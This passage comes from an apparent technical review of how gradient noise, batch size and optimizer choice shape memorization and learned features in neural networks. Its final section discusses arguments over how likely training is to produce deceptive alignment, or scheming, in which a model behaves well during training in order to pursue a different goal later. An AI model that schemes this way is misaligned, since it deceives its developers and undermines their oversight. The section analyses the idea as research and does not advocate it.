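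The two results are compatible because the networks faced different tasks. Rolnick and colleagues mostly added wrong labels by repeating the same images with different labels. No network can fit both labels when the same image is labelled 3 in one place and 8 in another, so full memorization was impossible. Their experiment tests how well a network can find a weak rule among contradictory labels, which large batches help it do. The experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues tests how well a network still applies the rule once it has memorized the exceptions. Neither experiment measures whether noise changes how much a network memorizes.

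The optimizers also differed. Rolnick and colleagues used AdaDelta, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, so some of the advantage they found for large batches may come from this rescaling.

Batch normalization, whose effect also depends on batch size, can further complicate such experiments. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares image networks trained with and without it on partly corrupted labels. At one learning rate, the networks without batch normalization fitted the corrupted labels less well in 18 of 20 cases.

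### Does a full batch memorize faster?

A more recent proposal concerns the speed of memorization. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums, assigned wrong answers to up to 80% of the training sums, and computed every gradient on the full training set.

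In the first few hundred steps, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. The explanation starts from the total gradient G_c of the correctly labelled examples and the total gradient G_n of the wrongly labelled ones. A small step against their sum lowers the loss per example at rates proportional to

G_c · (G_c + G_n) / N_c for correct labels

G_n · (G_c + G_n) / N_n for wrong labels

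where N_c and N_n are the numbers of examples. Suppose there are 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, the squared lengths of G_c and G_n are 1,000 and 100, and their dot product is −20. The rates are then 980/95 = 10.3 for correct labels and 80/5 = 16 for wrong ones. The two groups pull in partly opposite directions, but each wrong label still gets a stronger push because there are so few of them.

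According to Liu and Lu, a full batch applies this push towards the same wrong labels at every step. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, and a change that helps the network memorize the wrong labels in one batch generally doesn't help with the next. Small batches should therefore weaken or remove the early lead of the wrong labels.

Liu and Lu checked the first half of this on MNIST, again with full batches:

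| Share of wrong labels | Pass | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

These numbers are weak evidence of memorization. A network that has memorized nothing and gives the true digit for 2.9% of images gives one of the nine other digits for the remaining 97.1%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, it would match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance (97.1/9). The same calculation for the second pass gives 6.0% and 5.8%, also close to the measured values. The arithmetic result doesn't have this problem, because a network would match less than 1% of the wrong answers by chance there, and the larger networks eventually fit all of them.

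Liu and Lu argued that small batches reduce memorization but didn't test this, and it is hard to explain for plain SGD, where batch size doesn't change an example's total contribution over the same number of steps. Suppose one of 1,000 training examples has a wrong label. In full-batch training, it has a weight of 1/1,000 in every step. With batches of 10, it has a weight of 1/10 in one step out of 100. Over 100 steps at the same learning rate, both add up to 1/10. Small batches can reduce memorization only if the steps in between undo part of the example's effect, or if the optimizer rescales the gradient, as Adam does. Under Adam, a gradient that recurs at every step moves the parameters further than one that appears once among many unrelated gradients, so the proposal is more plausible for the AdamW runs that Liu and Lu mainly relied on.

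In *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, Bae, Song and Jeong (2024) pointed out that wrong labels contribute to the full gradient, whatever the batch size, and found that their share of it grew during training. On image tasks, networks at first correctly classified more and more of the mislabelled images, then lost this ability as they memorized the wrong labels.

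Noise helped when something else counteracted this steady push towards memorization. At each step, Bae and colleagues reset the weights, with a small probability, to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far. This undid recent memorization, and the noise made training follow a slightly different path after each reset. Resetting helped more with smaller batches and with a larger share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, a reset probability of 0.001 per step raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 86.3%. The baseline already used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain.

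### A rule beneath the memorized answers

Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks also show that a network can memorize wrong answers and still learn the rule. In networks that solve this task, each neuron's weights form a wave over the numbers from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even after training with 80% wrong answers, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, while the removed part mainly reproduced the memorized answers. The original network had therefore learned addition, but the memorized answers interfered with its output on new sums.

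A similar filter, which kept 20 frequencies in a transformer's output layer, reduced the share of wrong training answers the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. In the two-layer networks, removing whole neurons worked much less well than filtering frequencies, so the rule and the exceptions seem to share neurons.

A network can give wrong outputs on many inputs and still contain the rule that would give the right ones, so its behaviour is incomplete evidence of what it has learned. But the filter works because mathematicians know what a solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody has a comparable description of refusal or honesty. These runs used full batches, so they also show that a rule and memorized exceptions can coexist without gradient noise.

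### Label noise as a defence

Wrong labels encourage memorization if they stay the same throughout training. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that, in a simplified model, changing labels at random at every step can prevent memorization. Each of their n training examples consists of a signal, which has the same form in every example and reveals the label, and random d-dimensional noise unique to that example. A network can fit the training set by learning the signal or by memorizing the noise.

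In ordinary gradient descent, every example reinforces the signal, but only one example reinforces its own noise, so that noise gets 1/n as much reinforcement. Leaving out constants, the signal grows at a rate proportional to its squared length, and the memorized noise grows at a rate proportional to the noise's squared length divided by n. The noise grows faster if it is more than about √n times as long as the signal. Huang and colleagues assume that it is, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at most about 1/√n. For 200 examples, this makes the noise at least about 14 times as long as the signal, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They proved that ordinary gradient descent then reaches a training loss as low as desired but gets at least 24% of new examples wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong.

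Their alternative flips each label with a small probability p at every step. Once the network fits an example well, the correct label produces almost no gradient, but a flipped label produces a large one in the opposite direction. With p = 0.1, memorization stops growing when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, because the two gradients then balance on average. The signal keeps growing because flips in different examples largely average out. Test error becomes very small if d is much larger than n², while the training loss stays well above zero.

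In a simulation with n = 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and p = 0.1, the training loss stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily, whereas ordinary gradient descent fitted the data and did badly on new examples. The proof requires at least about n² dimensions, or 40,000 here, so the method worked with far fewer than the proof requires.

Mini-batch noise doesn't protect against memorization in the same way, because it fades as the network fits the data. The theory covers only a two-layer network trained with full-batch gradient descent on data with a weak signal. With a stronger signal, gradient descent can learn the rule without added noise.

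### Verbatim memorization in language models

Researchers usually test for memorization in a language model by checking whether it can continue a passage from its training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a common criterion, which counts a passage as memorized if the model is given the first 32 tokens and reproduces the next 32 exactly.

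In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues varied the pretraining batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens while keeping the total amount of text the same. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from public-domain books. Groups of 500 book passages appeared between 1 and 128 times.

Larger batches led to more verbatim recall, mainly of passages that appeared more than 32 times. The largest gap was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and unrelated passages score about 0.18. But the models trained with larger batches were also worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens a model finds plausible, was 22.9 at the largest batch size and 18.7 at the smallest, so the models were not compared at equal loss. Training at the largest batch size also took fewer steps, 42,501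 instead of 170,005. Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches or the larger number of updates that comes with them might explain the difference in recall.

The simple model of Adam used earlier predicts that increasing the batch size at a fixed learning rate does not change recall. A larger batch weakens the push from each appearance of a passage and the random movement between appearances by the same factor. The extra recall must then come from something the model leaves out, such as the poorer learning of general patterns.

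In a narrower check, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued pretraining a 160-million-parameter model with batches of 32 or 1,024 sequences, adding the same number of special sequences to each batch. At both sizes, the model was better at recalling the facts in those sequences than at extending those facts to other members of the same category. The paper doesn't compare how much the model memorized at each batch size, which is sensible because the added sequences' share of the larger batch was 32 times smaller.

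The most careful evidence on learning rates comes from fine-tuning. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on medical cases, invented job applications, and student essays containing personal details. Each medical case included a made-up patient identifier. To test memorization, they gave the model only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis. They scored how well the model's responses separated training examples from unseen ones, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

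Memorization rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs, where each run was stopped at its lowest validation loss. Longer training doesn't explain the increase. On the essays, the smallest models memorized least at the lowest learning rate, even though they trained for nine to ten passes over the data at that rate and three to five at higher rates.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared learning rates at matched loss. On the medical cases, after all runs had reached a training loss near zero, memorization scores based on the probability of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the highest and lowest learning rates. A second score, which subtracts what a model trained on other examples would predict, gave a gap of only about 0.1 for the 160-million-parameter model and half that for the smallest. Higher learning rates thus seem to reliably increase memorization,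 but the size of the increase depends heavily on the measure. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a larger step makes the model memorize more of an example each time it trains on it, but they didn't test this.

Training length can matter far more than these differences. In 35 comparisons on the job applications, models stopped at the lowest validation loss assigned, on average, 2.6 times as much probability to secrets in their training data as to unseen secrets. With longer training, the factor was 112. If the amount of training varies in an experiment on batch size or learning rate, researchers could easily mistake its effect for an effect of noise.

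Noise strength alone can't explain both the pretraining and fine-tuning results. A larger batch and a lower learning rate both reduce noise, whether measured by η/B or η/√B, but memorization rose with the larger batch in pretraining and fell with the lower learning rate in fine-tuning. Neither study raised the batch size and learning rate together, which could have kept the noise roughly constant while changing the length of each step.

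## How the choice of optimizer changes which features are learned

Noise strength couldn't explain the memorization results, so something else about the training step must matter too. The optimizer is an obvious candidate because it determines how far each weight moves for a given gradient. Its effect is easiest to see in a model with no gradient noise.

### Strong features first

Take the two-layer linear network from the discussion of stochastic collapse, which has to learn several components, each with its own strength s. Suppose the first layer carries a component with weight a and the second layer carries it with weight b. The network's version of the component then has strength ab and contributes ½(ab − s)² to the loss. Gradient descent pushes a upwards at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal and small, they stay equal, and the learned strength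 σ = ab changes at the rate

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Growth is proportional to σ, so a component that starts near zero stays small for a long time, then grows quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. If two components have strengths of 2 and 0.5 and both start at σ = 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final size at t = 1.9 and the weak one at t = 6.2. At t = 3, the network has learned 99% of the strong component and 4% of the weak one.

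Between these bursts of growth, training slows near *saddle points*, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The network gains a component each time it escapes a saddle, so it passes through a series of simple solutions on its way to the full one.

### Equal speed under Muon

Muon gives every direction in the momentum matrix about the same strength. *Spectral descent* is a simplified version that applies this exactly to the gradient and leaves out momentum. In the linear network it replaces both pushes with 1 for as long as ab is below s. Starting from zero, a and b then both equal t, so

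σ = t² until t = √s

and σ stays at s from then on. The component of strength 0.5 is complete at t = 0.71. At that moment the component of strength 2 has also reached 0.5, a quarter of its final size, and it finishes at t = 1.41. All components grow at the same rate, and the weakest finishes first.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare these two results in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They credit the spectral descent result to earlier work, which presented equal speed as an advantage when some classes are rare. They consider equal speed a disadvantage too, because the network no longer passes through the simple solutions.

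Both derivations assume infinitely small steps and gradients computed on all the data, so the difference between the optimizers comes entirely from the geometry of their updates, not from noise.

Optimizers that learn features in different orders can still reach the same solution. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same reversed order in a closely related problem. But when the starting weights were very small, both optimizers ended at the same solution, with the strength shared evenly between the two layers. The order can affect the outcome if training stops early, or if the data allow more than one solution and the features learned first already fit the data without the others.

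### How noise changes Muon

Gradient noise can bring the old order back. Muon's step ignores how large the gradient is in each direction, but once there is noise, a larger gradient more often keeps its correct sign. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, worked this out for the same linear network. If a component still lacks strength d = s − σ and the noise is normal with standard deviation ν, the average step is proportional to

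erf(d / (√2·ν))

The same formula explained earlier why Adam's steps make more progress in large batches. Without noise, the average step is 1 for missing strengths of both 2 and 0.5. With ν = 5, the average steps are 0.31 and 0.08, so the strong component again grows about four times as fast as the weak one. The argument also works for noise with infinite variance, because a single huge value can't lengthen a signed step.

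In simulations, a linear network trained with full-batch Muon learned the components together, but with small batches it learned them one after another. The accompanying formulas predict less delay than the simulations show, possibly because the formulas assume isotropic noise.

In a second experiment, noise affected the solution itself. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer network in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, on a task where only five inputs matter. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss, but its solution was far from the true one and used many irrelevant inputs. Sign descent recovered the true solution when it used small batches, or full batches with added Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise. In the sparse model of HaoChen and colleagues, by contrast, isotropic Gaussian noise kept ordinary gradient descent from finding the true weights. The effect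 of a given kind of noise can thus depend on the optimizer.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz measured *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a weight matrix. In an image transformer trained with Muon, effective rank was lower with small batches. For the product of two attention matrices, it rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. These differences exceed the variation between runs. But the amount of text was fixed, so quadrupling the batch size also cut the number of training steps to a quarter.

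### A pixel that gives the answer away

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network with the full version of Muon and ordinary batches of 64. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to predict the label. To find out which one a network relied on, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on misleading images in which, for example, a 3 carried the pixel for a 2.

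The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of the run, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel on misleading images, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD's preference remained stable when training was extended from 10 to 100 passes through the data, so training time alone doesn't explain the difference.

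Throughout training, a linear classifier could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer of either network. So both networks had learned both features, and the optimizer changed how much the output depended on each.

When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without it, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. The linear theory predicts this reversal. Gradient descent learns strong components before weak ones, so it learns a bright pixel first and a faint one late. Muon learns strong and weak components at the same time, which is a disadvantage when the spurious feature is weak and an advantage when it is strong. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

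Peak accuracy is a generous measure because it uses each network's highest accuracy during training. A developer could find that peak only by testing on images without the pixel, and could also train on those images.

### Finding a shared rule

The routing task, also from Dragutinović and colleagues, tests whether a network learns a rule that several situations share. It has seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the correct output depends only on the number. Each domain has its own linear input or output layer, and all the domains share one hidden layer.

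Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. Each input domain appeared with the output domain of the same number and the next one. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted these pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs on the 35 unseen pairs, but the spectral descent network did badly on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had an effective rank of about 4, as many as there are numbers to distinguish. With spectral descent the rank was much higher, as one would expect if the network had stored each pair separately.

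Learning speed is again the explanation. Examples from all 14 pairs strengthen a route that all domains share, but only one pair's examples strengthen a route specific to that pair. Under gradient descent, the shared route therefore grows faster and solves the task before the separate routes have developed. Spectral descent removes this advantage, so the outcome depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

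Both networks ended with almost no training error, so this is close to a matched-loss comparison, and the difference on unseen pairs reflects implicit bias. The comparison also limits how far Jacobs and Burkholz's result applies, because the spectral run used small batches and their noise did not restore the shared solution. The noise may have been too weak, since every batch contained one example from each of the 14 pairs and only the numbers varied.

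The third experiment used a transformer with two layers, each with two attention heads (a head is a unit that passes information between positions in a sequence). The model had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. With a step of −2, a sequence runs 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. Training covered steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD model predicted sequences with the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the Muon model predicted them poorly. The SGD model relied mostly on one head, while the Muon model used both about equally.

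That pattern fits a theorem in the same paper that, in a simplified form of attention, gradient descent brings heads into use one at a time, while spectral descent brings them all in at once. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed two, gradient descent used two and spectral descent used all 20.

SGD's advantage in the transformer disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or MLP blocks, or made the attention heads smaller. Language models normally use cross-entropy, layer normalization and MLP blocks. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step, so the failure isn't specific to Muon.

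Teaching the steps in a planned order did not help Muon, but another test supports the proposed mechanism. When the experimenters let AdamW update only one part of the network at first and gradually included the others, the model learned the unseen step much better, although this depended strongly on the learning rate. Imposing the one-by-one order by hand thus recovered some of the benefit of SGD, which had not needed this intervention.

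### Adam and SGD with spurious features

By contrast, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam did better than SGD on six benchmarks with spurious features.

One explanation for why Adam changes which features are learned is that it resembles sign descent, which moves every weight equally far. A feature with a small gradient can therefore grow as fast as one with a large gradient.

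They proved the consequence for a two-layer ReLU network and data in three clusters. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one above the other. The horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also uses the vertical position. Gradient descent turns every neuron to the horizontal direction and gives a straight boundary, while sign descent turns some neurons to the diagonals and gives a bent one. The proof uses the exact average gradient over unlimited data, so this result doesn't involve gradient noise either. In practice, with 5,000 examples, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher at a comparable training loss.

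The differences were much larger with spurious features:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, last layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Synthetic yes/no features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first row, the patch was red for zeros and green for ones and twos during training, and the test swapped these colours. In the second row, the network had to tell cars from trucks in the lower half of an image. A handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half matched the label in 95% of the training images. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of digit and vehicle had the lowest accuracy.

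Random guessing would score about 50% there, so the Adam network also followed the digit most of the time. Part of its advantage came from what it had learned about the vehicles. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label, both networks improved greatly, and the Adam network still scored higher.

The last row compares the optimizers at the lowest training loss that both reached, so it is the best evidence that Adam's advantage doesn't come only from fitting the training data better. The other benchmarks included bird photographs, celebrity photographs and two text datasets. On the text datasets, some of SGD's disadvantage may be because transformers are hard to train with SGD.

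### When a bias towards simple features helps

The two papers' results are consistent once we account for which feature is dominant. In the digit-and-vehicle images, the spurious digit is much easier to learn than the vehicle. Gradient descent learns the digit first, and because the digit already predicts most labels, little error remains to drive learning about the vehicle. Adam and Muon do better because they give weaker features more weight from the start. In the images with a faint pixel, the intended feature is dominant, so gradient descent's bias toward the dominant feature protects the network from relying on the spurious pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam also did worse than SGD in that case. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that simplicity bias isn't always harmful.

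The routing task fits this account if we count the rule shared by all domains as the dominant feature. This rule is dominant because it applies to every example, not because it is easy to see in any one of them.

In these experiments, the researchers built the features themselves and could strengthen one by changing a pixel. In web text or human ratings, nobody sets the strength of features such as "this answer is true" or "this answer pleases the reader", and few people would know how to measure it before training. Knowing the optimizer is therefore not enough to predict which of the two a model will come to rely on.

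### Choosing optimizers by their solutions

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design and choose optimizers for the solutions they produce, not only for their speed. A network's architecture limits which functions it can represent, and the optimizer and the data limit which of those functions training can reach. This matters most for large pretrained models, because a developer who fine-tunes one can no longer change its architecture but can still change the optimizer.

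Pascanu and colleagues give two examples, the first of which concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled in a different order, and stopped training on each version when test error was lowest. One of the optimizers they used was Shampoo, which is older than Muon but also treats weights as matrices, and which takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradient of another. Networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks better than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their internal representations had a lower effective rank.

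That last finding is in tension with the work on Muon, which mostly links matrix-based optimizers with higher rank. One measurement concerns the network's responses to data and most of the others concern its weights, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about predicting a solution from the family an optimizer belongs to.

Their other example is an optimizer that multiplies the step for each weight w by |w|^β, with β positive. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights stay near zero unless the network needs them to reduce the loss, and developers can delete the near-zero weights after training with little harm. Training becomes slower and harder to tune, which Pascanu and colleagues consider acceptable in exchange for a sparse network.

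They discuss two objections. The first is that changing how a model represents its weights can achieve the same effect as changing the optimizer. They accept this, and the sparse optimizer is itself a translation of such a method, but they reply that one form is often easier to use than the other. The second objection is that researchers shouldn't build preferences into training by hand when a model could learn what it needs from data. They answer that every optimizer has biases, so it is better to understand those biases and choose them deliberately.

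A more serious reply is that, for language models, an optimizer's benefits may come mostly from reaching a lower loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 2.3 percentage points higher accuracy on later tasks when trained with Muon than with AdamW. Its pretraining loss was also 0.029 lower with Muon, and they attribute the improvement mainly to that. If they are right, training longer with AdamW would produce much the same model.

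Their own method, Nexus, is the best counterexample. It takes a series of small steps on successive mini-batches with a copy of the model, then passes the total movement to an ordinary optimizer as if it were a gradient. On average, this pushes the weights towards places where different batches have similar gradients, much as Smith and colleagues' penalty does. Nexus makes this side effect of small-batch training a deliberate part of the update, with its own adjustable strength.

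The 3-billion-parameter model trained with Nexus had almost the same pretraining loss as the one trained with AdamW (1.602 versus 1.606), but its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was higher (40.3% versus 37.1%). Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell by about three points on one set of science questions. In a smaller model with exactly equal pretraining losses, Nexus raised average accuracy by 1.7 points. When Chen and colleagues made the effect four times stronger, the pretraining loss rose and most of the gain disappeared.

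An optimizer can therefore change what a language model is able to do at equal loss, if it is built for that purpose. Whether the familiar differences between AdamW and Muon also have this effect is a separate question.

### AdamW and Muon in language models

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, looked for the toy models' pattern in text. They trained language models on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences whose tokens they had shuffled. A model can learn a shuffled sequence only by heart. They then gave each model 128 tokens of a training sequence and tested whether it produced the next one:

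| Optimizer | Shuffled text | Ordinary text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 65.0% | 88.9% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 55.8% | 90.1% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 32.9% | 93.4% | 2.310 |

Muon scored higher on shuffled text partly because it had fitted more of the training data, reaching a lower training loss. The lower loss does not explain its lower score on ordinary text as easily, which suggests that the balance of progress between the two kinds of text depended on the optimizer. But the ordinary sequences also came from the training set, so the test measures recall rather than how well a model had learned the patterns of language.

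Muon's pretraining advantage over AdamW shrank or vanished when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-small on mathematics and code, and they suspect that a tendency to memorize explains this. They also found that models forgot less of their pretraining when fine-tuned with the same optimizer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) likewise reports that switching from Adam to Muon disrupts what a model learned in pretraining. Stronger updates did more damage, and LoRA, which limits the updates, reduced it.

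A larger study, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026), found little lasting harm from changing optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning. The team pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, choosing between AdamW and Muon at random at each step, with seven different probabilities. They then fine-tuned each model three times with each of the same seven mixtures and averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. After accounting for the separate effect of each stage's optimizer, matching the two stages changed the average by only −0.6 to +0.3 points. Using more Muon in fine-tuning generally improved scores.

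They also fine-tuned six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Muon had the higher average for five of them, though often by less than the variation between runs. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the two optimizers performed about equally. These results show no sign of the harm to mathematical reasoning that the toy experiments might suggest Muon would cause.

Learning-rate tuning accounts for some of the earlier disagreement. When Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining at one fixed learning rate, matched optimizers did better, but this advantage vanished once they tuned the learning rate for each combination. They also found, as Liu and colleagues had, that fine-tuning with the matching optimizer reduced forgetting of the pretraining text, but they measured this at a single learning rate. Benchmark scores would also not reflect changes in behaviours that the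 benchmarks don't test, such as refusals.

Comparisons between optimizers depend on what is held equal, as much as comparisons between batch sizes do. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal amounts of data, in small language and image models. When training time was equal instead, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. Under either comparison, a difference in behaviour between the two language models could reflect their different losses rather than the features their optimizers favour.

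## Arguments from training bias to a model's goals

The experiments so far measured accuracy, recall and the features a network relies on. Some AI safety researchers have argued, mostly without experiments, that training bias also makes a model more likely to acquire some goals than others.

### Drift towards low-noise regions

John Wentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, argued that SGD drifts from regions of weight space with strong gradient noise towards regions with weak noise. His analogy is a pollen grain in water that is warmer on one side. In the warm part, water molecules knock the grain about and it soon leaves. In the cold part it moves slowly and stays longer, so it spends more of its time there even though nothing pulls it in. For SGD, the drift is

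−(η/2B) ∇·Σ

The component of ∇·Σ for weight i is the sum, over all weights j, of the rate at which Σᵢⱼ changes as weight j increases. For example, if the noise has variance w₁ in every direction, the drift lowers w₁ at the constant rate η/2B. Wentworth adds that a typical run drifts this way but the average over runs need not, as in stochastic collapse.

In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes objected that slow movement in a region doesn't by itself draw anything there. Air molecules get stuck in the gaps of a rock pile, but at constant temperature the air is no denser there than in the open room. He wondered whether it matters if the noise depends on where a step starts or where it ends.

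Wentworth used a random walk to show that gradient noise makes a weight spend more time in quiet regions. Suppose a weight leaves a noisy region four times as often as it leaves a quiet one. In the long run it must cross equally often in both directions, so it spends 80% of its time in the quiet region. In the rock pile, by contrast, molecules enter as slowly as they leave, so the split stays even. Byrnes accepted this argument. Wentworth's version is the right one for SGD because SGD computes each gradient at the weights where the step starts.

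With anisotropic noise, however, the drift doesn't always lead to less noise. If the noise in one weight depends only on the value of a second weight, and the second weight's own noise is constant, the formula gives no drift. The penalty that Smith and colleagues derived would still push the second weight towards values that reduce the noise in the first, so the penalty and the drift are separate effects.

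The step from low noise to particular goals is much weaker. Wentworth says he has little theory or evidence about what the drift favours, though he suspects it favours modular networks. Gradient noise depends on the model's errors and on how strongly its outputs respond to its weights, not on why it gives those outputs. If two models with different goals both fit every training example exactly, neither has any gradient noise, so the drift can't favour one over the other.

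Even where noise causes a drift, it may not change what a network learns. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated this drift for networks that learn features one after another. SGD was typically slower than noise-free descent, but it still learned strong features before weak ones and, without label noise, ended at the same solution. Their results also show that the continuous approximation behind Wentworth's formula can be inaccurate. In one comparison, real SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the features, while a simulation of the approximation took 30.

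### Counting goals

*Deceptive alignment*, or *scheming*, means that a model behaves well in training because this will help it pursue a different goal later. Such a model acts just like one with the intended goal during training, so *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that the bias of training must determine which of the two it produces. Besides the intended goal itself, only a few goals amount to "find out what the developers want and do it". But almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to play along during training. If training picked among all these goals at random, it would usually produce a deceptive model.

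Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined this and related arguments and put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their main objection is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets most of the others wrong. Yet trained networks do generalize, even though they can also represent the functions that don't. In one experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better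 than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in weight space, to the ones SGD normally finds.

Byrnes replied that a proper count favours simple functions, because many more settings of the network's weights produce them. Such a count correctly predicts that networks generalize. This answers the objection, but it also means that the number of deceptive goals alone can't show whether deception is likely. Suppose the intended goal takes up a millionth of the weight space that fits the data, and there are a million deceptive goals. If each deceptive goal takes up 10⁻⁹ of the space, deception is 1,000 times as likely as the intended goal. If each takes up 10⁻¹⁵, it is a thousandth as likely.

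The answer also depends on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. A commenter replied that almost any description of the possible goals leaves friendly ones a tiny share. That is a fair reason for caution, but training is a specific process, and we would need to know how it selects among goals.

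These arguments assume that a model has a goal separate from the rest of its abilities. Belrose and Pope think that models learn many habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is only our summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there are no separate goals to count.

One experiment raised in the discussion of their essay involved a simpler kind of wrong goal. A game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge during training. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the data. Byrnes pointed out that these agents are far too simple to scheme, so the result is weak evidence about models that could.

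### How much simplicity could matter

Hubinger also compares the simplest goal of each kind. He assumes that all the models have the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in the length of the goal's description. A model with the intended goal has to store the whole goal, however complicated. A deceptive model can store a short goal such as "gold coins" and work out during use what its developers want to see. Working this out takes extra computation, which Hubinger counts against deception, but he expects developers to favour models large enough to do it.

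Carlsmith points out that "simple" can mean a short program in some programming language, few parameters in the network, or just "more probable". The last meaning makes the argument circular. Measuring simplicity in parameters, he estimates that the advantage of a simple goal is tiny. Any capable model has to understand honesty, whether or not it values it, so valuing it only takes the extra parameters needed to point to that concept as the goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive model saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

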